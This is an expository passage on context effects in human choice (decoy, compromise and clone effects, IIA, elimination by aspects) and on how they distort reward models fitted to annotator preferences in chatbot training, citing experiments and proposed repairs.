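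The format can change the gap even without a third option. In the two-option menus of Frederick and colleagues, people chose the cheaper television 33 per cent of the time when they read quality ratings and 53 per cent when they saw photographs, a difference of 0.83 in log-odds. Part of that difference may arise because a rating of 5.5 need not suggest the same quality as the picture that received it. But the difference was still 0.65 for the large gambles, where the wheel and the number represented exactly the same probability. A gap measured from a table therefore may not reliably predict how the same people would choose from pictures.

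There is less evidence on options described in prose than on options described with numbers. The orange juice descriptions had at most a dozen words and covered a single attribute, next to a price. The answers people compare when helping to train a chatbot are much longer and have no price or rating, so it is harder to tell when one dominates another.

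## A middle option: the camera experiments and the compromise effect

Leaving out dominated options prevents the classic decoy effect, but an added option can change the gap even when it isn't dominated. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson predicted that an option would gain simply by becoming the middle one. He argued that people who can't decide which of two attributes matters more want a safe choice, and the middle option gives them some of both. The similarity effect works against this, because an added extreme option is most similar to the middle one.

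### Televisions, calculators and batteries that nobody could buy

Simonson tested the prediction in 1989 on 372 marketing students. He described each product by two numbers and printed the range of each attribute across all brands on the market, so students did not have to guess from the menu what counted as high or low. For televisions, every menu included a \$299 set with a picture rating of 80 and a \$350 set rated 85. When the third set cost \$146 and was rated 65, 48 per cent chose the \$299 set and 43 per cent the \$350 one. When the third set cost \$503 and was rated 100, the shares were 23 and 51 per cent. The log-odds of choosing the \$350 set over the \$299 one rose from −0.11 to 0.80.

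Across televisions, apartments, calculators, batteries and mouthwash, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. The difference was significant in nine of eleven comparisons, one of them only at the 10 per cent level. One mouthwash gained only 2 points, and a calculator with 24 functions did slightly better at one end of a menu (47 per cent) than in the middle (45 per cent). Simonson also fitted a logit model with an extra term for being in the middle. After allowing for how important each student said the attributes were, being in the middle added 0.63 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, enough to turn an even split between two options into 65 to 35.

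In the battery menus, the third option was shown but out of stock. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 per cent chance.

| Third battery on display | Chose 12-hour | Chose 14-hour | Log-odds, 12-hour to 14-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% | 0.28 |
| 10-hour, out of stock | 66% | 34% | 0.66 |
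| 16-hour, out of stock | 40% | 60% | −0.41 |

Nobody could switch to the third battery, so the similarity effect could not interfere. Replacing one unavailable battery with another moved the gap by 1.07 and reversed its sign.

Simonson's explanation, that people choose the middle option because it is safe to defend, has weaker support than the effect itself. If it is right, students who expect to defend their choices in class should choose the middle more often. They did in a pilot with 147 students, but in the main study the difference was close to zero. Another 100 students predicted that a middle choice would attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify, and some described people who choose the middle as "wishy washy". Simonson also recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud. Those who chose a middle option usually gave its position as their reason, and they tended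 to deliberate longer than those who chose an extreme option, so they don't seem to have taken a shortcut.

### The cameras

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, reported 22 experiments on how context affects choice. Each had between 100 and 220 participants, mostly business and psychology students. The researchers used pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue where they could, and in several studies some participants received what they had chosen.

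In the camera experiment, 106 people chose between a Minolta X-370 at \$169.99 and a Minolta Maxxum 3000i at \$239.99, and they split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose the Maxxum 7000i at \$469.99. In this second group, 22 per cent chose the cheapest camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive.

If the logit model were right, the \$470 camera would have taken its 21 per cent equally from the other two, leaving each with 39.5 per cent. Instead, the log-odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from 0 to ln(57/22), or 0.95. Rounding the shares to a quarter, a half and a quarter would give ln 2, or 0.69, but the sampling uncertainty is larger than that difference, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Choices from the pair would show no preference between the two cameras, while choices from all three would show a preference larger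 than the 0.85 between the two bicycles, even though none of the three cameras is a bad buy.

The middle camera's share of all choices rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which would violate regularity, but a rise that small could easily be chance. The relative shares are stronger evidence. If every buyer had fixed values, the people who moved up to the \$470 camera would mostly be those who had preferred the middle camera, the better-equipped of the original two, so it should lose more buyers than the cheapest one. Simonson and Tversky call this prediction the betweenness inequality and say it follows from fixed values under very plausible conditions. Correlated noise, which can account for the similarity effect, therefore makes the camera result harder to explain.

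### Extremeness aversion and tradeoff contrast

Simonson and Tversky explained their results with two principles. One, extremeness aversion, extends loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, to comparisons between options. Compared with the \$470 camera, the \$170 one has a large advantage in price and a large disadvantage in features, and the reverse is true of the \$470 camera. If disadvantages count for more than advantages, the comparison makes both cameras less attractive. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either. When only two cameras are offered, neither is more extreme than the other, so extremeness aversion favors neither.

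Sometimes people avoid only one of the extremes, which Simonson and Tversky call polarization. When people chose between an Emerson cassette player at \$40 and a top Sony at \$150, 51 per cent chose the Emerson and 49 per cent the Sony. Adding a \$65 Sony cut the Emerson's share to 9 per cent, while the \$65 Sony took 48 and the top Sony 43. The log-odds of the top Sony over the Emerson rose by 1.60, a larger shift than in the camera experiment, and here the added option was the middle one. Offering two Sonys may have contributed to the shift, but the same pattern appeared with unbranded dental insurance, where adding a mid-priced plan raised the share of the most expensive plan from 43 to 55 per cent. Simonson and Tversky speculate that people mind having the lowest quality more than paying the highest price, because quality is the purpose of the purchase.

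In tradeoff contrast, an option looks better or worse depending on the rate at which one attribute trades for another among the other options. If a computer with 320K more memory costs \$200 more, the extra memory looks like a bargain when memory is more expensive in the other options and a poor deal when it is cheaper. Simonson and Tversky treat the decoy effect as an extreme case, in which one option beats another outright, and they also looked for milder cases.

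In one of these, people chose among petrol of 87 octane at \$1.01 a gallon, 90 octane and 93 octane at \$1.21. The 90-octane petrol cost \$1.08 for some people and \$1.14 for others. At \$1.08, it beat the 93-octane petrol by 68 to 32 when only those two were available and by 64 to 9 when all three were, so the log-odds rose from 0.75 to 1.96. At \$1.14, it led by 67 to 33 when only those two were available but trailed by 23 to 29 when all three were, so the log-odds fell from 0.71 to −0.23. At the lower price, the first step up in octane cost 7 cents and the next cost 13, which made the middle petrol look good. At the higher price, the first step cost 13 cents and the next cost 7. Being in the middle doesn't always help. Simonson and Tversky acknowledge that the similarity effect could also explain the loss at \$1.14, and that extremeness aversion could explain the gain at \$1.08.

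### Choices made after an earlier menu

Exchange rates seen in earlier choices can also affect later ones. To test this, Simonson and Tversky had people choose from three pairs of computers, then from two more pairs. In the first three pairs, extra memory cost \$4 per K for half of the people and \$0.50 per K for the rest. In the last two pairs, which were the same for everyone, it cost \$2 per K. The participants also chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, knowing that one participant would receive the gift he or she picked. The first three pairs of gifts implied a price of either \$15 or \$5 per coupon, and the last two pairs implied a price of \$10, as in the choice between \$47 with five coupons and \$37 with six. About 50 people saw each version.

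In two further experiments, people first chose from a single pair, with about 110 people in each group. For computers, 20K of extra memory cost \$300 in one group's pair, and 460K cost \$100 in the other's. For tyres, 5,000 extra miles of warranty cost \$24 in one group's pair, and 20,000 cost \$6 in the other's. Everyone then chose between the same two computers or the same two tyres. The table gives the share who picked the option with more memory, coupons or warranty. The shifts in log-odds are calculated from these shares.

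| Later choice | After an expensive rate | After a cheap rate | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, three earlier pairs | 52% | 18% | 1.60 |
| Gifts, three earlier pairs | 53% | 27% | 1.11 |
| Computers, one earlier pair | 62% | 32% | 1.24 |
| Tyres, one earlier pair | 67% | 43% | 0.99 |

Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with paper towels and dental insurance. They considered whether the earlier pairs had widened the range of memory or price, making later differences look smaller, but rejected this explanation because Huber and Puto had found in 1983 that range had no significant effect. The question is less settled than Simonson and Tversky suggest, since Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, include an effect of range among the established findings about decoys.

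Every question in these experiments had exactly two options, yet a researcher who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the last choices would get a utility gap that differed by 1.0 to 1.6 between groups. Showing people only pairs, as most developers of reward models do, therefore doesn't remove the influence of options they remember from earlier questions. Annotators who compare chatbot answers often judge many pairs in a row, so the same could happen to them, but chatbot answers have no price per K, and these experiments can't show how large the carry-over would be. Shuffling the questions would spread the influence of any one pair, but everyone would still see the same average exchange rate, which the researcher chose.

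### The 1993 formula

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, turned these ideas into a model with one part for earlier options and another for those on display:

$$V_B(x,S)=\sum_i \beta_i\,v_i(x_i)+\theta\sum_{y\in S,\;y\neq x}R(x,y).$$

Here $V_B(x,S)$ is the value of option $x$ on menu $S$ for someone who has previously seen the options in $B$, the background. The first sum runs over attributes. The level of attribute $i$ that the option offers is $x_i$, and $v_i(x_i)$ is what that level is worth. The weight $\beta_i$ depends on the background, so a person who has just seen expensive memory gives memory more weight. The second sum compares $x$ with each other option $y$ on the menu, and $\theta$ sets how much these comparisons count. $R(x,y)$ is the relative advantage of $x$ over $y$:

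$$R(x,y)=\frac{A(x,y)}{A(x,y)+D(x,y)}.$$

$A(x,y)$ is the total value of $x$'s advantages over $y$, summed across the attributes on which $x$ is better, and $D(x,y)$ is the corresponding total for the attributes on which $x$ is worse. Disadvantages are weighted more heavily than advantages of the same size, and the difference in weight increases with their size.

An invented example shows how the model produces a compromise effect. Suppose a cheap camera is worth 3 for price and 1 for features, a middle camera 2 and 2, and an expensive camera 1 and 3. With weights of 1, each is worth 4 before any comparison. Let a disadvantage of size $t$ count as $t+t^2$, so sizes 1 and 2 count as 2 and 6. Between neighbouring cameras, the relative advantage is 1/(1+2), or 1/3, in both directions. Between the two extremes, it is 2/(2+6), or 1/4. When only the cheap and middle cameras are offered, both have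 a value of $4+\theta/3$. Adding the expensive camera raises the middle one by another $\theta/3$ but the cheap one by only $\theta/4$, so the middle camera now leads by $\theta/12$.

If disadvantages counted double at every size, the relative advantage would be 1/3 in every comparison and the effect would vanish. Loss aversion is therefore not enough unless large disadvantages also count more than proportionately. The same formula also produces a decoy effect. A camera worth 1.5 on both attributes is worse than the middle camera on each, so the middle camera's relative advantage over it is 1. The cheap camera's relative advantage over it is only 2/3, so replacing the expensive camera with this decoy makes the gap $\theta/3$.

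Only the functions $v_i$ in the formula stay the same in every context, which makes them the natural candidates for a stable utility. They are difficult to estimate because, as *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) points out, the analyst has to specify both the attributes and how the weights respond to context. The model also can't explain the similarity effect, as Usher, Elhalal and McClelland (2008) note in *The neurodynamics of choice, value-based decisions, and preference reversal*. Landry and Webb compared it with their own model and three others, and found that it predicted the compromise and decoy effects but none of seven further patterns, such as the extra weight people give to an attribute when it is split into two.

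### Whether choosing the middle is a mistake

Tversky and Simonson regarded context effects as errors. They wrote that "people err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task" (quoted by Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016, in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*). The same year that Tversky and Simonson wrote this, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a menu can give the chooser information. In his example, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest likes tea just as much in both cases, but learns something about the host from the second offer.

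Economists have applied similar reasoning to shopping. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a 1997 account by Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer, in which people are unsure how much they value a feature but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone who considers herself a typical amateur photographer may not know which features she needs. If she assumes that the range of cameras in a shop reflects the range of customers, the middle camera is a sensible guess. Her choice depends on the menu because she uses it to work out what she wants.

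Some of the experiments fit this explanation. Simonson and Tversky themselves accept that someone who has just seen memory at \$4 per K can reasonably conclude that \$2 is a good price. An out-of-stock battery can also be informative, since it still shows what manufacturers make.

The gifts are harder to explain this way. A person who is only just willing to give up \$10 for a book coupon learns nothing about her own taste for books from a menu that implies \$5 or \$15. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment with people who had first looked through five cameras, including all three from the original menus, and the compromise effect remained. These people knew the same amount about the market whichever menu they got, although they could still have inferred something from which cameras the researchers then offered them. Information probably accounts for part of the effect, particularly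 with unfamiliar products, but it is hard to see how it could account for all of it.

Howes and colleagues offer another defense of the effect. They argue that people who can judge values only roughly make better choices on average if they also compare the other two options with the third.

The answer affects how a researcher should interpret the 0.95. If choosing the middle option is an error, the even split from the pair is the better guide to what people want, and the researcher should discount the shift. If people learned something useful about cameras from seeing the \$470 model, the buyers who chose from the pair were less informed, and the larger gap may be closer to the truth.

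### Later evidence

Researchers have since found compromise effects outside questionnaires about products. Landry and Webb cite a 2010 study by Geyskens and colleagues that found one among real shoppers. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reported compromise, decoy and similarity effects in a task where people made perceptual judgments instead of stating preferences. Errors about what is on a screen are hard to explain by a wish to defend one's taste or a guess about what other customers want. But the decoy result from that line of work later turned out to depend on how the experimenters arranged the shapes, so the compromise result may also depend on details of the display.

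Simonson and Tversky also describe how Williams-Sonoma sold a bread machine for \$275 and later added a slightly larger one for \$429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the \$275 one almost doubled. Simonson and Tversky cite this as a real-world example of tradeoff contrast, but without a comparison shop we can't know how much of the increase the new machine caused.

Frederick and colleagues could not repeat decoy results from the 1992 paper. This is a reason for some caution about its other findings, although those experiments tested inferior options rather than middle ones. Simonson and Tversky expected their effects to be weak among people with settled preferences, such as a shopper who always buys the same brand. Detecting context effects also depends on the menus used. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp had people choose repeatedly among products and compared the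 logit and probit models with one that allows for context effects. In one study, all three predicted the choices equally well. The context model did better in a second study, for which the researchers had designed the menus to distinguish between the models. A logit model may therefore fit the available data well but wrongly predict choices from a different menu.

The size of the effect may also depend on how people express their preferences. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, argue that context changes people's choices more than it changes the prices they say they would pay. Asking for a price might therefore give a steadier measure of preference strength than counting choices. That measure would be in money instead of log-odds, and the experiments with earlier menus suggest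 that prices seen beforehand could still affect it.

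## Near-duplicate options and a reward model that preferred the less popular answer

Decoys and middle options seem to change how people see the other options. A near-duplicate can change a measured gap just as much without doing that. In 1960, a year after Luce published his choice axiom, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to it with an example about records. A person is choosing between a piece by Debussy and a Beethoven symphony. The shop then adds an equally good recording of the same symphony with a different conductor. Anyone who wanted the Debussy presumably still wants it, yet under Luce's rule the Debussy record has to lose share to the new Beethoven.

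Economists now usually use buses as the example. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, so her utility gap between the two is 0. The bus company adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable, and she doesn't care about the colour. IIA requires the odds of car to red bus to stay even, and the odds of red to blue are also even, so each of the three must have a share of one third. IIA therefore predicts that her probability of driving falls from one half to one third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

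More plausibly, she still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The log-odds of the car over the red bus are then ln 2, or 0.69, although she likes driving no better than before. With $n$ buses that differ only in colour, the log-odds are $\ln n$, so ten buses would give 2.30, about the same gap as a 91 to 9 split between two options. Listing more buses can make the gap arbitrarily large without changing anything the commuter cares about.

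A clone can also reverse the sign of a gap. If the commuter takes the red bus 55 per cent of the time when the car is the only alternative, adding the blue bus splits that share into 27.5 per cent for each bus and leaves the car at 45 per cent. The log-odds of the red bus over the car fall from 0.20 to −0.49. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, point out that this violates even order independence, a weaker condition than IIA. Order independence requires only that added options never change which of two options people choose more often. Kohli and Jedidi cite five experimental papers from 1958 to 1969 that found violations of this condition.

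### Choosing by elimination

Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people choose by eliminating options. In his theory, elimination by aspects, each option is a set of aspects, such as being a bus or being red. The chooser picks one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. She then repeats this with the aspects that still distinguish the remaining options until one is left.

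Kohli and Jedidi work through Debreu's records this way, and the steps for the buses are the same. Suppose "car" has a weight of 10, "bus" has 9, and "red" and "blue" have 1 each. When the choice is between the car and the red bus, the bus's two aspects have a total weight of 10, so each option wins half the time. When the blue bus is also available, the weights add up to 21. The commuter picks "car" with probability 10/21, which eliminates both buses, so she drives. She picks "bus" with probability 9/21, which eliminates the car, and then chooses between the buses by colour, so each bus gets half of the 9/21. She picks "red" first with probability 1/21 and takes the red bus, and the same goes for "blue" and the blue bus.

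The car's share is therefore 10/21, or 48 per cent, and each bus has 5.5/21, or 26 per cent. Nearly all of the blue bus's riders come from the red bus. If the colours mattered less, the shares would be closer to 50, 25 and 25. If the buses had nothing in common, so that "bus" weighed 0 and each colour weighed 10, all three shares would be one third. The logit model is the special case in which no two options share an aspect.

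In this model, the weights of the aspects stay the same from menu to menu, while the log-odds between two options depend on which other options share their aspects. A researcher who knew the weights could predict the log-odds for any menu, but would first have to list the aspects. Kohli and Jedidi report that the model has been little used in practice, and suggest this is partly because it had no theory of the noise in people's choices. They supply one by showing that the model amounts to a logit model applied to aspects instead of whole options. Tversky had already shown that choosers who maximise a utility with a random part could produce the same probabilities. The model therefore obeys regularity, so it can explain the effect of clones but not a decoy that raises its target's share.

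### When two of the three answers are the same kind

Near-duplicates are common in text because the same thing can be said in many ways. Xu and colleagues imagine a chatbot guessing people's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each be chosen half the time, and adding "feline" as an option shouldn't make "dog" less popular. A logit model that gives the three words equal utility predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time.

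Their main example has two kinds of message. Sixty per cent of people want the popular kind, 40 per cent want the unpopular kind, and nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If the menu has one message of each kind, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A reward model fitted to these choices learns

$$r_{\text{unpopular}}-r_{\text{popular}}=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\ln\frac{2}{3}\approx-0.41,$$

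which is a gap of 0.41 in the majority's favour. If the menu has two messages of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind, the majority splits its choices between two equally good messages. The shares become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the reward model learns

$$r_{\text{unpopular}}-r_{\text{popular}}=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=\ln\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29.$$

The less popular kind of message now has the higher score. The gap between the scores has moved by ln 2, the same amount as when the blue bus was added. Training a chatbot on this reward with $\beta$ at 0.1 would multiply the odds of that kind of message by about 18.

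In practice a language model often writes the options, so nobody decides how many of each kind appear. Xu and colleagues work out when the failure occurs if each of the $n$ messages on a menu is an independent draw from such a model. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that a draw is of the popular kind and $p$ the share of people who want that kind. For menus of three or more messages, and with enough data, the reward model favours the wrong kind when

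$$p<F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{\,n}}{1-\zeta^{\,n}-(1-\zeta)^{n}}.$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average fraction of the menu that is of the popular kind, among menus that contain both kinds. The failure occurs when popular messages make up a larger share of the options than of the choices. For a four-option menu and a language model that writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, the numerator is 0.8 − 0.4096 = 0.3904, the denominator is 1 − 0.4096 − 0.0016 = 0.5888, and $F$ is 0.66. The reward model would therefore prefer the less popular kind if the majority were 60 per cent, but would prefer the popular kind if it were 70 per cent. The table gives the majority needed in other cases.

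| Share of drafts that are the popular kind | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 78% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 85% |

When people choose between two answers, any majority is enough for the reward model to prefer the more popular one. With longer menus, the required majority rises as the language model gets better at writing what people want, because more menus contain several popular answers that split people's choices. Training on such data would tend to undo the language model's improvement.

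Xu and colleagues also prove that the trained chatbot ends up writing almost only unpopular messages, and that direct preference optimisation has the same fault. The outcome is this extreme because they multiply the reward by the number of recorded choices, so the penalty for drifting from the original model matters less as data accumulate. With a fixed penalty, a reward gap of 0.29 in the wrong direction would tilt the chatbot towards unpopular messages, but not necessarily that far.

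### The Oppenheimer experiment

To test whether a real reward model would go wrong in this way, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected 200 answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and 200 from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. On each question, they instructed it to favour a concise answer with probability 0.3 and an informative one with probability 0.7. The annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, however many answers were offered.

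The researchers then trained two reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. Each training set had 800 questions. In one set, every menu had one answer from each source. In the other, every menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The researchers tested both models on 1,000 new pairs.

The model trained on pairs predicted the annotators' choice about 70 per cent of the time. That is roughly the best possible result, since annotators who split 70 to 30 will contradict even the best fixed ranking 30 per cent of the time. The model trained on menus of four was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

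The size of the error follows from the shares. In pairs, the gap in favour of GPT-4's answers should be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, the same as for the two bicycles. If IIA held, the lone GPT-3.5 answer would win only 12.5 per cent of the time against three GPT-4 answers, because its strength would be 3 against a total of 24. It actually won about 30 per cent. A logit model can account for the extra wins only by giving it a higher score. Each GPT-4 answer won about 23 per cent, so the best-fitting gap is ln(0.30/0.233), or 0.25, in favour of GPT-3.5. (The paper illustrates this with a concise answer that wins 2/5 of the time in pairs, and says that IIA would raise its share to 2/3 against three informative answers. The formula gives 2/11.)

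The experiment is small, and Xu and colleagues report only this prompt, though they say others led to similar results. Real annotators would probably care which of the three informative answers they got, and the more they cared, the less those answers would behave like clones. The researchers also chose the three-to-one menu. With two answers from each source, the shares would have been about 35, 35, 15 and 15 per cent, and the fitted gap would have been the correct 0.85. Still, a larger reward model would probably not have avoided the error, because the model scores each answer independently of the rest of the menu, and the gap between the scores that best fit these choices has the wrong sign.

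Two other training methods in the paper go wrong even when options are compared in pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, uses the log-probability that the chatbot assigns to a message as that message's score. If popular messages beat unpopular ones 60 to 40, each popular message must be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. But if the chatbot could write ten popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, the unpopular ones together get 100/115 of the probability, or 87 per cent. The near-duplicates can have this effect without being shown to anyone. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

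### Fixed preferences in a mixed crowd

In the 60 to 40 example, each person always prefers the same kind of option, popular or unpopular, whichever menu they see. IIA fails because the reward model treats everyone's choices as if they came from one typical person.

The failure would occur even if each person followed the logit model exactly. Suppose each person gives messages of the kind they prefer a strength of 9 and other messages a strength of 1. In a choice between one message of each kind, the 60 per cent who prefer the popular kind choose it 90 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent choose it 10 per cent of the time, so the popular message wins 58 to 42 overall. When a second popular message is added, each popular message wins about 32 per cent of the time and the unpopular one 36 per cent. The log-odds of choosing an unpopular message over a popular one rise from −0.32 to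 0.11, even though no individual's log-odds have changed.

Pooling can't explain Simonson's result with out-of-stock batteries. A group of people with fixed preferences would have divided between the two available batteries in the same way whichever third battery was on display, so the display must have changed some people's choices. Pooling also can't explain decoy effects that violate regularity, because a group of people with fixed rankings always satisfies it. In Xu's example, regularity holds because a popular message falls from 60 to 30 per cent and the unpopular one stays at 40.

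The mixture can also exist within one person. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) review studies in which people chose twice between the same two similarly valuable gambles, and typically changed their answer about 25 per cent of the time. In a study by John Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices in five sessions, and only one gave identical answers in the last three. Rieskamp and colleagues describe theories in which a person's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and fixed utility theories, in which utilities stay constant and the choice itself is partly random. Tversky thought the order in which a person considers aspects is fixed at any given moment but varies between moments. A commuter who has car days and bus days would then split her bus trips between two near-identical buses, just as a crowd of drivers and bus riders would.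 Her repeated choices would violate IIA even though the menu had not influenced her on any single day.

A developer who sees only pooled choices may not be able to tell whether the annotators share the same preferences. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the types of annotator behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Pairs are safer for fitting a single score, but they hide the disagreement among annotators that makes such a score misleading.

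Pooled choices also conceal how strongly people feel. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can recover a population's average reward from pairwise choices in every case, even with unlimited data and only two annotators. Suppose one response beats another 60 per cent of the time. If both annotators choose it 60 per cent of the time, the average reward gap between the responses is 0.41. If one annotator chooses it 99 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent, their gaps are 4.60 and −1.32, and the average is 1.64. The pooled record is the same in both cases, but the average preference is four times as strong in the second.

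### Which records avoid the failure

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a long menu into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether the conversion helps depends on what people recorded. The table shows five methods applied to the 60 to 40 population, assuming people order equally good messages at random.

| Menu | What people record | How the developer fits it | Gap in favour of the popular kind |
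|---|---|---|---|
| One popular, one unpopular | Their pick | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Two popular, one unpopular | Their pick | Logit | −0.29 |
| Two popular, one unpopular | Their pick | Bradley–Terry, counting the pick as a win over each other message | −0.29 |
| Two popular, one unpopular | A full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
| Two popular, one unpopular | A full ranking | Bradley–Terry on every pair in the ranking | 0.41 |

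If people record only their favourite, converting that choice to pairs doesn't change the result. When someone picks one popular message, the data contain no comparison between the other popular message and the unpopular one, so the unpopular kind still wins 4 to 3. A full ranking takes annotators longer but includes the missing comparison. Splitting the ranking into pairs recovers the correct gap, whereas fitting Plackett–Luce to it gives the right direction but makes the preference look much stronger than it does in pairs.

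### Clones in pairwise data

Clones can change the scores even when people see only pairs, again because people disagree. Procaccia and colleagues explain that when no single set of scores fits every pair, the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others in the data. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the data includes.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 15 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C 60 to 40, while B beats C 75 to 25. Counting a tie with itself as half a win, A has an average win rate of 57 per cent and B has 55, so A gets the higher score. B does better than A against C, and adding a near-copy of C counts that advantage twice. B's average rises to 60 per cent and A's only to 57.5, so B now gets the higher score, even though nobody's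 opinion has changed and A still beats B 60 to 40.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation, although the added response was not necessarily a clone. When the data covered only two responses, R and B, the RLHF-trained model almost always produced B, which the majority preferred. When the data also covered a third response, the model almost always produced R.

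Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of clones with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward when trained on the original data. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art ranked first.

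Their fix weights each response by how unusual it is. The method places responses in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if a square has responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the original and the copy have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, and the other two weights change little. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In the example with A, B and C, the two copies of C would share one response's weight, and A would stay ahead. In the Paris data, the average rewards for food, art and romance were about the same with and without the clones.

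Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method always has this stability if similar responses have similar value to every annotator and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. The second condition is hard to meet in practice because chatbots usually write new responses for each question, so a given response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first. The method also requires choosing how to measure similarity and where the space of possible responses ends, and both choices affect the weights. The Paris data were an example built to expose the problem, and the paper doesn't estimate how common it is.

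*Jackpot!* recommends a different repair, which replaces scores with a maximal lottery. This is the response, or random mixture of responses, that wins at least as often as it loses against any alternative. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same idea under the name Nash learning from human feedback. In the simulation, the lottery chose B whether or not the third response was in the data, but it doesn't satisfy IIA in general. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by equal margins, the lottery chooses each response with probability one third, but if C is removed, it always chooses A. It also chooses the popular kind with certainty whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99, so it can't measure how strong a preference is.

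### Building similarity into the choice model

The repair closest to elimination by aspects comes from robotics, where researchers use the logit model to infer what people want from the paths they choose. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide the strength of each option by its total similarity to everything on the menu, itself included:

$$p(a,A)\propto\frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{c\in A}s(a,c)}.$$

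Here $s(a,c)$ is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. The divisor is 1 for an option with no near-duplicates and 2 for each of two clones, so the clones together get the share that one of them would have had alone.

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the group offered one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group had the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The logit model predicted that the left route's share would fall to 23 per cent, and the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5. The actual share was 41 per cent. This result counts fairly clearly against the logit model, but with only 37 people in the group it is too imprecise to confirm the similarity model. Each person chose only once, so a mix of people who prefer left and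 people who prefer right could also explain it.

For Xu's menu of three, the formula divides the strength of each popular message by 2 and recovers the correct gap of 0.41 from the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The result depends heavily on how similar the analyst assumes the two popular messages are. The gap is 0.12 with a similarity of 0.5 and −0.29 with a similarity of 0, so the same choices can favour either kind of message. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on features chosen in advance. In their simulations, their model also gave worse estimates than the logit model when the simulated people chose according to the logit model. When they pooled demonstrations from 12 people guiding a robot arm, its estimates varied more from one sample of alternative paths to another than the logit model's did.

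### Training on several responses today

Collecting more responses per question has not by itself removed the problem. In their 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi still list Plackett–Luce for rankings, and it assumes IIA at every step. Some data record only the favourite from a list, as when a user picks one of several suggested replies. Whenever one kind of answer makes up a larger share of the list than of the choices, a developer who fits a logit model to such data would risk the failure that Xu and colleagues found.

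Many developers avoid it by having people compare two responses at a time or by converting full rankings into pairs, though clones can still shift the scores as Procaccia and colleagues describe. Other methods that use several responses don't involve choosing from a menu. In group relative policy optimisation, for instance, a chatbot writes a batch of answers to one question, and training favours those whose reward is above the batch's average. The reward model scores each answer separately, so near-duplicates in the batch don't change one another's scores. But if the reward model learned its scores from lopsided menus, the chatbot will still be trained towards the wrong answers.

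## A robot that is wrong about which options the person considered

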